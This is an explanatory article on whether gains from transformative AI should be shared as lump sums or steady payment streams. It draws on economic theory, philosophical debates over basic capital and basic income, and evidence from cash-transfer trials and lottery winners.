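# Lump sums or steady streams for distributing gains from transformative AI

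## What there is to share and the forms a payment can take

Lump sums and steady streams are two ways of giving people a share of a large gain. A lump sum is paid once, or in a few instalments close together, with no promise of further payments. A stream pays at regular intervals, for a fixed term or for life. Pension schemes, lotteries, oil-rich states and aid charities have had to choose between the two. The choice has come up again because of transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most work. Such systems could make a few firms and their owners very rich, and several politicians and AI companies have proposed giving the public part of the proceeds.

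### Why the gains may go to owners

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy that needs physical capital (machines, including computer chips and robots) and the thinking that directs it, which either people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks require a person, human thinking stays scarce, and in the long run wages keep a stable share of income however good AI becomes at everything else. Once AI can do every essential task, chips and robots become the scarce input instead, and capital's share of income rises towards 100% while labour's falls towards zero. Capital is much less evenly spread than the ability to work. The wealthiest tenth of US households held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, and the bottom half held about 2%, according to EconoTimes' *US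 labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

The US labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, has been falling for some time. For decades after the Second World War it stayed between 60% and 65%. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). AI probably explains little of the fall so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, 2026). In July 2026, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr likewise saw little evidence of economy-wide job displacement.

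A falling labour share does not have to mean falling pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering labour's share, but would still widen inequality because capital ownership is so uneven. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, describes a future in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity and the gains spread widely. The case for a public payment is strongest if machines replace most human work and ownership of those machines stays concentrated.

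### What "lump sum or stream" runs together

The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill by US senator Bernie Sanders, values half the stock of the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $20,600 each. A fund holding that stock could pay out the whole amount once, or keep the shares and pay 5% a year, about $1,030 each. For a family of four, the single payment would be about $82,000, more than a third of what the median US household owns.

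The frequency of payments also matters. A dividend of $1,030 a year is $86 a month. In another Federal Reserve survey that EconoTimes cites, 31% of respondents lacked the cash for a $500 emergency expense. A yearly payment would cover that expense twice over in the month it arrives, while someone paid monthly would need to have saved six payments. A yearly dividend is therefore somewhat like a lump sum, and a study of monthly payments may be a poor guide to its effects.

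How long payments last determines who benefits. A stream can run for a few years, for the recipient's life or for as long as the fund exists. A permanent fund also pays people who are not yet born. A lump sum for today's residents reaches later generations only if their parents save some of it.

Payments can be a fixed amount or can follow the value of the fund. Fixed payments let people plan, but Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed dollar amount would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They suggest linking the amount to total output or to the stock of capital. A payment linked to the fund rises and falls with how well AI companies do. The payout rule, the formula that sets how much a fund pays out each year, determines how much of each swing reaches the recipient.

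A legal entitlement to a set amount is a different asset from a payment that legislators vote on every year, even if the two have so far paid the same. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the state legislature sets the amount. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A recipient who had budgeted on the 2022 payment would have received less than a third of that amount in 2025.

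People can also receive cash or a claim on capital. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every member of a population. Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal claim on capital or its returns. A public wealth fund falls between the two. It is a fund of investments owned jointly by the state or all citizens, and it may pay a public dividend, which is a regular payment to each resident or member from the income of a common fund or resource. The money can come from taxes, from shares that companies hand over, or from a windfall clause, which is a firm's advance promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. The source of the money does not determine the form of the payment.

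In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a tax on capital income that finances a basic income can spread after-tax incomes as evenly as basic capital does, provided that the payment keeps pace with capital income. Basic capital needs no such indexing because the claim grows with the capital behind it. Unlike basic capital, the tax leaves the shares with a narrow group, which has a reason to move its capital abroad and to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than its profits.

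The last choice is whether holders may sell their claims. Growiec and colleagues argue that holders should not be able to transfer or accumulate them, because basic capital would otherwise stop reducing inequality. People short of money could sell to people who have plenty, and ownership would concentrate again. However, a ban on sales would hurt someone who needs $20,000 now and has no other way to raise it. Owners who can sell at a fair price can turn their claim into a lump sum if they want one, while a ban in practice limits them to a stream of payments.

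### What a yearly payment is worth today

To compare $20,600 now with $1,030 a year, one needs a common measure. Present value is the sum today that is worth as much as a series of future payments at a stated interest rate. At 5% interest, $95.24 in a savings account grows to $100 in a year, so a certain payment of $100 next year is worth $95.24 today. The same $100 in thirty years' time is worth only about $23. For a level payment *C* every year for ever, starting a year from now, at an interest rate *r*, the values add up to a simple formula:

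*C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*/(1 + *r*)² + *C*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *C*/*r*

At a 5% discount rate, $1,030 a year for ever is worth $1,030/0.05, or $20,600, the same as the lump sum. At other rates the two values differ. The table also gives the value of a stream that stops after forty years, about as long as an adult in mid-life might expect to receive a payment for life.

| Interest rate | $1,030 a year for ever | $1,030 a year for 40 years | Lump sum |
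|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about $34,300 | about $23,800 | $20,600 |
| 5% | about $20,600 | about $17,700 | $20,600 |
| 8% | about $12,900 | about $12,300 | $20,600 |

The rate that matters to a recipient is their own, which depends on what they can earn on savings, what they pay on debts, and how much they mind waiting. Someone with no debts whose savings earn a safe 3% should prefer the permanent stream, because $20,600 in their account would shrink if they withdrew $1,030 a year. Someone who owes money on a credit card at 20% should prefer the lump sum, because at that rate the stream is worth only $5,150. People under a liquidity constraint, who cannot borrow against future income or draw on savings, tend to have high personal rates. Many of them are poor, so the poorest recipients may have the strongest reasons to prefer a lump sum.

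Having fewer years left to live also favors the lump sum. At a 5% discount rate, the payments are worth about $8,000 to a person who has ten years to live and doesn't want to leave anything to heirs. For a person with forty years to live, the two offers are worth the same at a rate just under 4%, compared with 5% for a stream that never ends.

All these figures assume that the payments arrive. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance each year, starting before the first payment, that a government abolishes the scheme for good. At 5% interest, the expected value of the permanent stream then drops by more than half, from $20,600 to about $9,800. A rational person who distrusts the government may take the lump sum for that reason alone. The figures also assume that the payment stays level. If the fund grows faster than it pays out, later payments rise and the stream is worth more than the table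 shows.

### Outcomes and the evidence for them

People may not choose the form that serves them better. A person may take the lump sum out of impatience and regret it, or take the stream and later be unable to pay for a move or a training course. Four outcomes therefore matter here: what recipients spend, how much they work, their wellbeing (including health), and whether the scheme survives politically.

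Economists summarize the first of these with the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that a person spends within a stated period. Someone who receives $20,600 and spends $1,030 of it in the first year has a marginal propensity to consume of 5% for that year, while someone who receives $1,030 and spends all of it has one of 100%, even though both spend the same amount. The equivalent for work is the marginal propensity to earn, the change in a person's earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. It is usually a small negative number. A value of −0.1 means that someone with an extra $1,000 of unearned income earns $100 less.

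That response is an example of an income effect, a change in behaviour that comes purely from having more money, not from a change in the pay for an extra hour of work. Unconditional cash transfers, which place no requirements on how recipients spend the money or what they do, come close to isolating this effect. A benefit that shrinks as earnings rise does not isolate it, because it also reduces what recipients gain from each extra hour of work.

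To show that a payment caused an outcome, researchers need a comparison group that resembles the recipients in everything except the payment. They can create one through random assignment, choosing at random who receives the money so that, with enough participants, the groups differ only by chance. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control divides people in a way that is close to random. A lottery is the clearest example, because only luck separates winners from losers who bought the same tickets.

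Either method can show what a lump sum or a stream does compared with no payment. Choosing between a lump sum and a stream requires a test in which both groups receive equal total value and only the timing differs. If one group gets $1,000 at once and another gets $100 a month for two years, the second group receives $2,400, and any advantage it has may come from the larger amount. Even equal dollar totals only approximate equal value, because money that comes later has a lower present value, and how much lower depends on each recipient's interest rate.

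Few studies meet this standard, mostly for practical reasons. Governments and lotteries usually pay in only one form, so there is nothing to compare. Research budgets run for a few years, so a trial can compare a lump sum with two years of instalments far more easily than with an income for life. Two groups that both receive money also tend to differ less from each other than either does from a group that receives nothing. A trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large. The timing of the follow-up survey can also skew the result. After one year, the $20,600 group would have received all its money, while the $1,030 group would have received a twentieth of that sum, with the rest still to come.

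Much of the available evidence therefore comes from comparing a study of lump sums with a separate study of streams. The two studies usually also differ in their participants, country and payment amount, and any of these differences may explain a gap in the results.

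## What economic theory and political philosophy say about the form of payment

The standard economic theory of saving gives a reason to expect that a lump sum and a stream of equal value will have the same effects. In Milton Friedman's permanent-income model and Franco Modigliani's life-cycle model, both from the 1950s, people decide what to spend based on everything they will have over their lives. If they can save and borrow freely, the timing of the money doesn't affect how much they spend or work.

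### When the form makes no difference

Suppose that a person lives from year 0 to year *T* and can save or borrow any amount at an interest rate *r*. In year *t* they spend *c*ₜ, work *h*ₜ hours at an hourly wage *w*ₜ and receive a public payment *b*ₜ. They begin with savings *A* and leave nothing to heirs. Their lifetime budget constraint, in which each Σ adds up the years from 0 to *T*, is:

Σ *c*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵗ = *A* + Σ *w*ₜ*h*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵗ + Σ *b*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵗ

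The left-hand side is the present value of everything the person spends. The right-hand side is their savings plus the present value of their wages and the public payments. A lump sum puts all the payments in year 0 and a stream spreads them over later years, but only their total present value enters the constraint. Two schemes with the same present value therefore allow the same combinations of spending and work. Someone who cares only about how much they consume and work will choose the same combination under both, and only their bank balance along the way will differ.

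A homeowner who can save or borrow at 5% interest is offered either $20,600 now or $1,030 a year forever. They want to spend $5,000 on a new roof this year and spread the rest evenly over the future. With the lump sum, they pay for the roof and bank the other $15,600, which earns $780 a year. With the stream, they borrow $5,000 and pay $250 a year in interest, which leaves $780 of each payment. Either way, they get the roof and $780 a year. If they would rather use the money to work fewer hours next year, either payment lets them cut the same number of hours.

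Researchers sometimes assume this equivalence in their methods. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) studied Swedish lottery winners, some of whom received monthly instalments for 10 to 50 years. To pool them with lump-sum winners, the researchers converted the instalments to a present value using a 2% annual discount rate. This is safe only if people respond to both kinds of prize in the same way, which can also be checked with the Swedish data.

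The equivalence holds only if people can borrow at the same interest rate they earn on savings, stick to their plans, know how long they will live and trust that the payments will come. Few people meet all of these conditions.

### When people cannot borrow

If no bank will lend to the homeowner, they can still replace the roof right away with the lump sum, but with the stream they have to save most of the first five payments before they can replace it. A lump-sum recipient can turn the money into a stream by banking it and withdrawing a little each year, but turning a stream into a lump sum requires borrowing. For someone who can save safely and keeps to a plan, the lump sum is therefore never worse, and it is better for anyone who needs a large amount early.

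Steady payments can be better than a lump sum where saving is difficult. Cash kept at home loses value to inflation, and thieves may take it. A recipient who wants a steady income over ten years would do better if somebody else held the money and paid it out monthly. Many poor people can neither borrow nor save easily. Difficulty borrowing favors a lump sum, while difficulty saving favors steady payments. Which problem matters more depends largely on whether they have something expensive to buy.

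### A model of saving up for an investment

In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) modelled this situation to interpret a trial in rural Kenya, where only 13% of households had a bank account. The charity GiveDirectly gave adults in some villages about $500 each, in two instalments two months apart. In other villages it paid adults about $22.50 a month for two years, which has the same present value as the $500 at a discount rate of 8% a year. In a third set of villages it paid adults the same monthly amount and promised that the payments would last twelve years.

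In the model, each household chooses how much to spend every month so as to get the most from consumption over its whole horizon, giving slightly less weight to later months. Its wealth *A* changes from one month to the next according to:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ(*A*ₜ + *y*ₜ − *c*ₜ), with *A*ₜ never below zero

Here *y*ₜ is income, including any transfer, and *c*ₜ is spending. The ban on negative wealth means that households can't borrow. *R*ₜ is what a dollar saved this month is worth next month. It starts below 1, so ordinary savings shrink. Some households have an opportunity, such as opening a small shop, that raises *R*ₜ well above 1. To use it, they must first pay a sunk cost (one they can't recover) that is more than their initial wealth plus one month's income.

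Households without such an opportunity want to keep their spending steady. On the twelve-year stream, they can spend each payment as it arrives. With a lump sum or a two-year stream, they have to save some of the money, and they lose part of what they save. The long stream therefore suits them best, and the model predicts that they will save least under it.

For households with an investment opportunity, the lump sum covers the sunk cost, and high returns begin immediately. A household on a monthly stream has to cut its spending and build up savings that are losing value. On the two-year stream, the payments have nearly run out by the time it has saved enough, so it has little left to put into the new business. Saving is just as hard on the twelve-year stream, but the household can then invest years of further payments at the high return. The model therefore predicts more investment under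 the twelve-year stream than under the two-year one, even during the first two years, when both groups receive identical payments. It also predicts more investment under the lump sum than under the two-year stream, but the lump sum can lead to more or less investment than the twelve-year stream. Under every form of payment, households are more likely to invest if they are patient or start out richer.

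Suppose a market stall costs $400 and a recipient of $22.50 a month saves half, or $11.25. Saving $400 takes 36 months. A two-year stream ends when the recipient has saved only $270, while a twelve-year stream covers the stall by the end of its third year and continues for another nine. A $500 lump sum buys the stall on the first day and leaves $100 for stock. If the stall earns $20 a month, the lump-sum recipient will have made $720 from it before the twelve-year recipient can buy one.

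Poor returns on saving make the wait longer. If savings lose 1% of their value each month, the recipient needs 44 months instead of 36. If they lose 3% a month, the balance can never rise above $375, so the recipient can never buy the stall, however long the payments last. A couple who pool their savings put aside $22.50 a month. Without losses, they reach $400 in 18 months, so even the two-year stream is long enough.

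In the simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, whether households invested also depended heavily on the size of the payment relative to the purchase. Each household started with $1,432 in wealth, and the lump sum was $3,000, both in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. When the investment cost $2,900, households with an opportunity to invest did so immediately if they received the lump sum, later if they received payments over twelve years, and never if they received payments over two years. When it cost $1,450, all three groups invested immediately. Doubling the transfers also led all three groups to make the $2,900 investment, although those on streams took longer.

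These simulations show how the mechanism could work, but they don't measure its strength in Kenya. The paper's main text sets the monthly value of *R*ₜ at 0.9 before the investment and 1.2 after it, so ordinary savings lose 10% a month and the business earns 20% a month. The notes to its graphs give 0.95 and 1.5 instead. The simulated short stream also lasts only 12 months, half as long as the real one, so it adds about $1,570 to a household's income, compared with a lump sum of $3,000. The argument about payments that stop too soon would still hold without this difference, but the simulated gap between the two forms may be too large.

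Banerjee and colleagues mention other reasons why a long stream could encourage investment. Recipients may be able to borrow against it, or may take more risks because they know they will always have a basic income. A shopkeeper can also expect neighbours to have money to spend for years. In the trial's early results, businesses grew more under the lump sum and the twelve-year stream than under the two-year stream, as predicted, but any of these reasons could have contributed.

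People can also turn a stream into lump sums themselves. In a rotating savings and credit association, each member pays a fixed amount into a pot every month, and the members take turns receiving the whole pot. If 36 people each pay $11.25, the pot comes to $405, and one member a month can buy a stall. The last member waits three years, the same as when saving alone, but the average wait falls by about half. Recipients of a two-year stream could not run this group, because their payments would stop after 24 rounds. In Kenya, the twelve-year recipients paid far more into such associations than the other groups.

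### Self-control, long lives and doubtful promises

The arguments so far assume that recipients carry out their own plans. In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted planner who has to manage a series of doers, each of whom cares only about spending now. The planner wants to save, but the doer controls the spending. A stream limits the damage because the doer can waste only one payment at a time. People who know they are impulsive might reasonably choose the stream even if it were worth a little less than the lump sum.

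In later work, Shefrin and Thaler argued that people also sort money into separate mental accounts. They spend most of what they regard as current income, much less of what they regard as assets, and hardly any of what they regard as future income. A regular monthly payment looks like income, whereas a large single payment looks like an addition to wealth. People may therefore save more of a lump sum than of a stream with the same value, although temptation alone would lead them to save less of it. But they may treat a small lump sum as income and spend it. They could regard a yearly dividend of $1,030 as either income or wealth.

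A stream for life also protects people against outliving their money. Imagine a large group of retirees who each have $100,000, earn no interest and don't want to leave anything to heirs. Half will live for 10 more years and half for 30, but nobody knows who is in which half. A retiree who manages alone and wants to be sure of never running out can spend only $3,333 a year, and has a 50% chance of dying with about $66,700 unspent. If the whole group pools its money, everyone can draw $5,000 a year until death, because the average member lives for 20 years. An insurer can offer the same arrangement as an annuity, a contract that exchanges a lump sum for regular payments. But people who expect to live long are the most eager to buy annuities, so insurers have to charge more than average life expectancy would justify. A public stream avoids this problem if it covers everyone.

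Doubt about future payments favours the lump sum, and it also changes how people use a stream. If a stream has a 5% chance of being abolished each year, the payment due in twelve years has only a 54% chance of arriving. In the Kenyan model, a household that expects its payments to stop early has less reason to save up for a business, so a long stream that people distrust may have the same effects as a short one. Banerjee and colleagues chose twelve years partly so that recipients would see the income as close to permanent. A lump sum in a recipient's own account is harder for a later government to take back, but paying it in instalments weakens that protection. If a grant is paid in four yearly parts starting today, the same yearly risk means there is about a 14% chance that the last part never arrives.

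### Capital grants or an income for life

Political philosophers have argued about the form of payment on other grounds, asking what a society owes each of its members and at what age. Thomas Paine proposed both a lump sum and a steady stream in *Agrarian Justice*. He wrote it in the winter of 1795–96, and an English edition came out in 1797, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Thomas Paine*. Paine held that the uncultivated earth was the common property of humanity, so landowners owed everyone else a ground rent. He proposed to collect it by taking a tenth of all inherited property, and more where the heirs were distant relatives. The fund would pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50 until death. Paine insisted that the money was "a right and not a charity", and rich people would have been entitled to it too.

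Paine wanted to pay the £15 as a lump sum because starting a livelihood requires a minimum outlay. A young couple with £30 between them could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres, and Paine thought it cheaper to prevent poverty this way than to relieve it later. The pension provided for old age, for which people might fail to save. Some objected that a workman with higher wages would not save the extra, and Paine replied that society should then guard it for him in a common fund. Under his budget for England, £4 million a year would go to 400,000 older people and £1.35 million to 90,000 young adults, so the pension would take about three quarters of the money. Prabhakar (2018), in *Are Basic Capital Versus Basic Income Debates Too Narrow?*, criticizes modern writers for overlooking this combination and treating the two forms as rivals.

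The two ideas had become separate proposals by the middle of the nineteenth century. Cunliffe and Erreygers (2000), in *Basic Income?*, describe two little-known writers who seem not to have known of each other's work. In 1848 Joseph Charlier, from Brussels, proposed an income for everyone, funded by land rents, to secure a right to subsistence. In 1853 the philosopher François Huet proposed a capital grant for every young adult, funded by inheritance taxes, to give them the means to work independently. Each wanted to stop people from converting his form of payment into the other. Charlier's constitution made the right to the income inalienable and protected it from creditors, while Huet wanted the law to stop people from turning the grant into a lifelong annuity.

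The modern dispute began with two similar proposals, which *Redesigning Distribution* (Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs, 2003) presents together. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, American law professors, would give every US citizen a stake of $80,000 at the age of 21, in four yearly instalments of $20,000. A 2% tax on personal wealth above $230,000 would fund the stakes at first, and recipients who had done well would repay theirs with interest when they died. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, would instead pay everyone a basic income for life.

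Ackerman and Alstott argue that a stake gives people more power to shape their lives than a monthly income does. A 21-year-old who wants to become a car mechanic needs $20,000 for training. On $400 a month, which they take to be worth about the same as the stake, that person would have to save every payment for more than four years. A newly married couple with $160,000 could buy a small house and both work less while their children are young. They think small monthly payments help with this month's bills but do not encourage anyone to look decades ahead.

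Ackerman and Alstott also think it right that a woman who dies at 35 should have received her full stake, because each person has one life to shape, however long it lasts. A stream of $400 a month from the age of 21 would have paid her only $67,200, worth about $47,500 at 21 if interest is 5%. Van Parijs replies that the stake's advantage is partly an illusion, because nobody knows at 21 that they will die young. The woman might have put the money into an annuity, or into a business that had earned nothing by the time she died.

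In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), as Cunliffe and Erreygers summarise it, Van Parijs accepted that a grant gives people more freedom at the moment they receive it, unless they can borrow easily. But he raised three objections. Some people would squander the money and end up destitute. People also change so much over a lifetime that a 20-year-old should not be free to gamble with the resources of the 40-year-old they will become. Even those who remain the same person might want protection from their own weak will. Ackerman and Alstott reject the claim about identity because they think adults must take responsibility for their past mistakes, but they accept some protection for old age and add a basic pension to their plan. Van Parijs therefore sees no difference between the two proposals after 65, and the disagreement is about the years between 21 and 65.

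*Basic Income versus Basic Capital*, a chapter on this debate, describes it as a conflict about the temporality of justice. If justice requires only a fair start, a society has met its obligation once it has paid the stake, but that is not enough if justice requires that nobody be destitute at any age. Better evidence about how people spend money would show how often a fair start leads to destitution later, but it would not settle which of these justice requires.

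### What an $80,000 grant is worth as an income

A fair comparison also requires the lump sum and the stream of payments to be worth the same. Van Parijs disputes the figure of $400 a month, showing that the equivalent monthly payment depends on the interest rate, on what recipients have to repay and on who receives the income.

| How the $80,000 becomes an income | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Recipient uses up capital and interest between 21 and 65, at about 5% above inflation | $400 |
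| Recipient spends the interest at 5% and returns the capital at death | $333 |
| Recipient returns both capital and interest at death | $0 |
| Government shares one year's grant budget among everyone aged 21 to 65 | about $160 |

Van Parijs considers a return of 5% above inflation very generous. At 2%, someone who used up the stake by age 65 would get only about $230 a month from it. He believes Ackerman and Alstott prefer repayment with interest, which would turn the grant into a loan. Most people would then do best to invest it safely and never touch it.

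The last row reflects a difference in who benefits. A government that introduces the grant pays only people turning 21 that year and leaves out everyone already older. Those turning 21 are about one in 42 of people aged 21 to 65, so the same money could pay everyone in that age range a much smaller amount, about $1,900 a year. Van Parijs starts from the income instead and calculates that a grant equivalent to $600 a month, roughly what European minimum-income schemes then paid a single person, would have to be about $300,000.

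Ackerman and Alstott see a political advantage in starting with the young. Tony Blair's government in Britain was then planning "baby bonds", small sums that would grow in an account from a child's birth until age 18. Ackerman and Alstott calculate that the first year's budget for the bonds would have given each working-age adult $1.25 a month if it had been divided among them. Few voters would have noticed that income, but a promise of several thousand dollars to each newborn might win support long before the government had to pay the larger costs.

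### The danger of wasted grants

Ackerman and Alstott coined the word "stakeblowing" for the most common objection to their plan, that people will waste the money. Someone with $80,000 can lose it all in a casino, while someone who gets $400 a month can lose only $400 before the next payment. They reply that the mechanic and the young couple do not plan to gamble the money away, and that a government should not restrict their choices to protect other people from themselves. They would give those who waste their stake only enough public help to keep them from starving.

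This is a good argument against treating all adults as irresponsible, but taxpayers who help a stakeblower pay for part of an income on top of the grant. If they refuse to provide more than the minimum, a bad decision at 21 can leave someone poor for decades.

Van Parijs also objects that a stake meant to equalise opportunities could widen the gap, a problem that respect for choice does not answer. Young people with good schooling, attentive parents and useful connections will on average make better use of the money. Others are more likely to choose the wrong course, house or business, even if they don't gamble. The same $80,000 is therefore worth less to those who start with less. The strength of this objection depends on how often people from poorer backgrounds lose their money, and Van Parijs gives no figures. The Kenyan model suggests the opposite for poor people who have a good investment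 to make but can't pay for it.

Paying the stake in instalments is a partial remedy. With four yearly instalments, a person who wastes the first $20,000 has three more chances, and friends and parents have time to object. The mechanic loses nothing because one instalment covers the whole course, but somebody buying a house may have to wait until the fourth. Instalments do little for a person who puts all four into the same failing business, because the problem is poor judgment rather than impulse. Ackerman and Alstott also require a high-school diploma, and people without one receive only the yearly interest on their stake. Van Parijs calls this a basic income as a consolation prize for dropouts. The diploma rule restricts about a fifth of each age group, and many of the rest could still lose their money.

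A stricter version would release money only for purposes an official had approved. Ackerman and Alstott reject this because the borderline cases would look absurd. An official might approve a hair salon and turn down a street musician, or pay for a course at a divinity school but not a stay in Buddhist monasteries.

Ackerman and Alstott prefer to give people a grant and let them convert it into an income. They argue that anyone who wants a monthly income can buy an annuity with their stake, whereas people who receive Van Parijs's basic income can't exchange it for a grant. They compare his scheme to a spendthrift trust, a legal device for keeping a careless heir from touching an inheritance. But the people who most need protection from impulse are the least likely to buy an annuity, which weakens the argument. Private annuity payments also depend on life expectancy. Van Parijs notes that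 women, who tend to live longer, would get a smaller monthly payment than men for the same $80,000, although a public pension in old age removes most of this difference.

People could turn a stream into a lump sum by borrowing against their future income or selling it. Van Parijs would not allow this, and he would protect the income from creditors. He still expects lenders to be more willing to lend to people with a secure income. That is plausible for small loans, which a borrower can repay out of monthly income, but a bank has little reason to lend $20,000 against payments it cannot claim if the borrower defaults. Ackerman and Alstott predict that the would-be mechanic would go to a loan shark instead and pay a much higher rate. The ban on selling that Growiec and colleagues recommend for universal basic capital would create the same temptation. Without such protection, however, people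 could lose their whole future income through one bad loan.

Mixed schemes avoid some of these problems. *Eroding Capitalism* (2015) discusses the philosopher Stuart White's argument for providing capital grants alongside basic income and public services. A government could pay a moderate sum early in adult life and the rest as an income, or pay an income by default and let people exchange a limited part of it for a lump sum. By Ackerman and Alstott's figures, the mechanic could take $20,000 for the course and convert the remaining $60,000 into an income of $300 a month.

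## Evidence from lottery winners

Lotteries award money by chance, in sums far larger than most research budgets could pay. But people who buy more tickets win more often, and frequent players may differ from occasional ones in how they work and save. Researchers must therefore compare players who had the same chance of winning each prize. Cesarini and colleagues did this with records of more than 220,000 Swedish prizes. When they instead followed the same people before and after a win, without accounting for their odds of winning, the estimated effect on earnings was about 50% larger.

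### Lump sums and monthly prizes in Sweden

Sweden's state-owned gaming company sells a scratch card called Triss. Some winning cards entitle the holder to appear on a morning television show, where a further draw sets the size of the prize. Some winners draw a lump sum of between 50,000 and 5 million kronor. Others draw two tickets, one for a monthly payment of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor and one for how long it lasts, from 10 to 50 years. Chance determines which type of prize a Triss winner receives. Some American lotteries instead let winners choose between a lump sum and instalments, which makes comparisons harder because patient people may prefer the instalments.

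Cesarini and colleagues converted monthly prizes to present values at 2%, roughly Sweden's real interest rate over the previous fifty years. At that rate, the smallest monthly prize is worth about 1.1 million kronor and the largest about 19 million. The researchers then compared winners only with others who had won the same type of prize, in the same year and under the same prize plan. This gave them separate estimates of how much less people earned for each extra krona of lump sum and for each extra krona of monthly prize.

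The two estimates were similar, as the life-cycle model predicts, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The finding is valuable because the streams lasted for decades.

However, the test is not very precise. Across all the Swedish lotteries, winners earned 1.07 kronor less a year for every 100 kronor won, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.15. If the data were split into two equal halves, the standard error for the difference between them would be roughly twice as large, or 0.30. The standard error for the difference between the two Triss groups is probably higher still, because they account for only 57% of the prize money. This rough calculation suggests that the study might not detect a difference even if the response to monthly prizes were 50% larger or smaller than the response to lump sums.

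The 569 monthly prizes were also larger, averaging about 3 million kronor, ten times the average of the 3,268 lump sums. If each extra krona matters less as prizes grow, people might respond more strongly to a monthly payment than to a lump sum of equal value, and the larger size of the monthly prizes would hide the difference. Cesarini and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind, but it was not statistically significant.

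The results also depend on the interest rate used to value the monthly prizes. At 5% instead of 2%, the largest prize is worth about 11 million kronor instead of 19 million, so the same fall in earnings is about 70% larger per krona of value. For ten-year prizes the change is only about 15%. People with expensive debts or little patience may well discount later payments at more than 2%, in which case streams reduce work more per krona of value than the study suggests.

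### How much winners cut back on work

For each million kronor they won (about $140,000), Swedish winners earned about 80,000 kronor less before tax over the next ten years, roughly half a year's income. Their earnings fell immediately, and the yearly loss stayed close to 1% of the prize. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week per million kronor, or 60 hours a year. The share with a job fell by about two percentage points. About half of the lost earnings at first, and about a third after six years, came from people leaving work altogether. Most of the rest came from shorter hours.

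Winners did not change employers, occupations or industries more often than other players, and they were slightly less likely to be self-employed. This is evidence against the idea, central to the case for capital grants, that many people would start a business if they had the money. But the average Swedish winner was 49, and people of that age who wanted a business may already have started one.

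The state also bears part of the cost when winners work less. For a prize of a million kronor, a winner's output, measured by the employer's total wage costs, fell by about 14,000 kronor a year. The winner's after-tax income fell by only about 6,000, because the winner paid less tax and received more in pensions and other benefits. A government that paid out similar sums would have to count the other 8,000 kronor a year as a cost of the scheme, at least where taxes are as high as Sweden's.

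Ten years is too short to show the full response of young winners, who have decades of work ahead of them. Cesarini and colleagues therefore fitted a life-cycle model to the ten-year results and used it to estimate the lifetime marginal propensity to earn after tax. The model assumes that people retire at 65, die at 80 and can borrow freely.

| Age at win | Lifetime marginal propensity to earn | Share of the effect in the first ten years |
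|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.19 | 17% |
| 30 | −0.16 | 22% |
| 40 | −0.13 | 38% |
| 50 | −0.11 | 73% |
| 60 | −0.05 | 100% |

On these figures, a 20-year-old who wins $100,000 earns about $19,000 less over a lifetime, but only about $3,100 of that in the first decade. The table comes from the 2015 working paper. In the version Cesarini and colleagues published in 2017, the estimates range from −0.17 at age 20 to −0.04 at age 60. The figures for young winners depend heavily on the model, and there is little direct evidence for them, although winners under 45 did respond more strongly twenty years after the prize than the whole sample did in the first ten years.

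Winners' spouses also cut back on work, by about half as much as the married winners did. If couples simply pooled all their income, it would not matter which of them had won. Because winners responded more, paying each adult separately may affect work differently from paying the same total to one member of each household.

### Larger responses in the United States

American winners cut their earnings by about twice as much. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used US tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare households before and after a win, with later winners as a control group. Most of the prizes were lump sums. For each extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year. The drop was $1.30 for the quarter of households with the lowest incomes before the win and $3.10 for the quarter with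 the highest.

Golosov and colleagues also estimated how much of the prize households set aside to use each year. An extra dollar of this yearly income reduced labour earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid about 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it could spend about 60 cents more. The 50 cents refers to household earnings before tax, whereas the Swedish lifetime figures of between 5 and 19 cents refer to the winner's earnings after tax, so the two are not directly comparable. On the simpler yearly measure, the Swedish figure is 1.07 per 100 won, or 1.32 with spouses included. Golosov and colleagues still found smaller responses in Europe when they used comparable measures, and they warn against using one country's estimates to predict responses in another.

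If small payments reduced earnings at the same rate, an adult who received $20,600 would earn about $470 less a year by the American estimate and about $220 less by the Swedish one. For most workers, either amount is a few days' pay.

A study of Massachusetts lottery winners gives some reason to doubt that people respond to payments in proportion to their size. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (1999), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Supply*, surveyed people who had played in the mid-1980s. The major prizes were paid in yearly instalments over twenty years, so the study concerns steady streams. The researchers compared 93 people who received an average of $15,000 a year with 144 who received an average of $80,000 a year, and with 259 season-ticket holders who had won a single prize of $5,000 or less.

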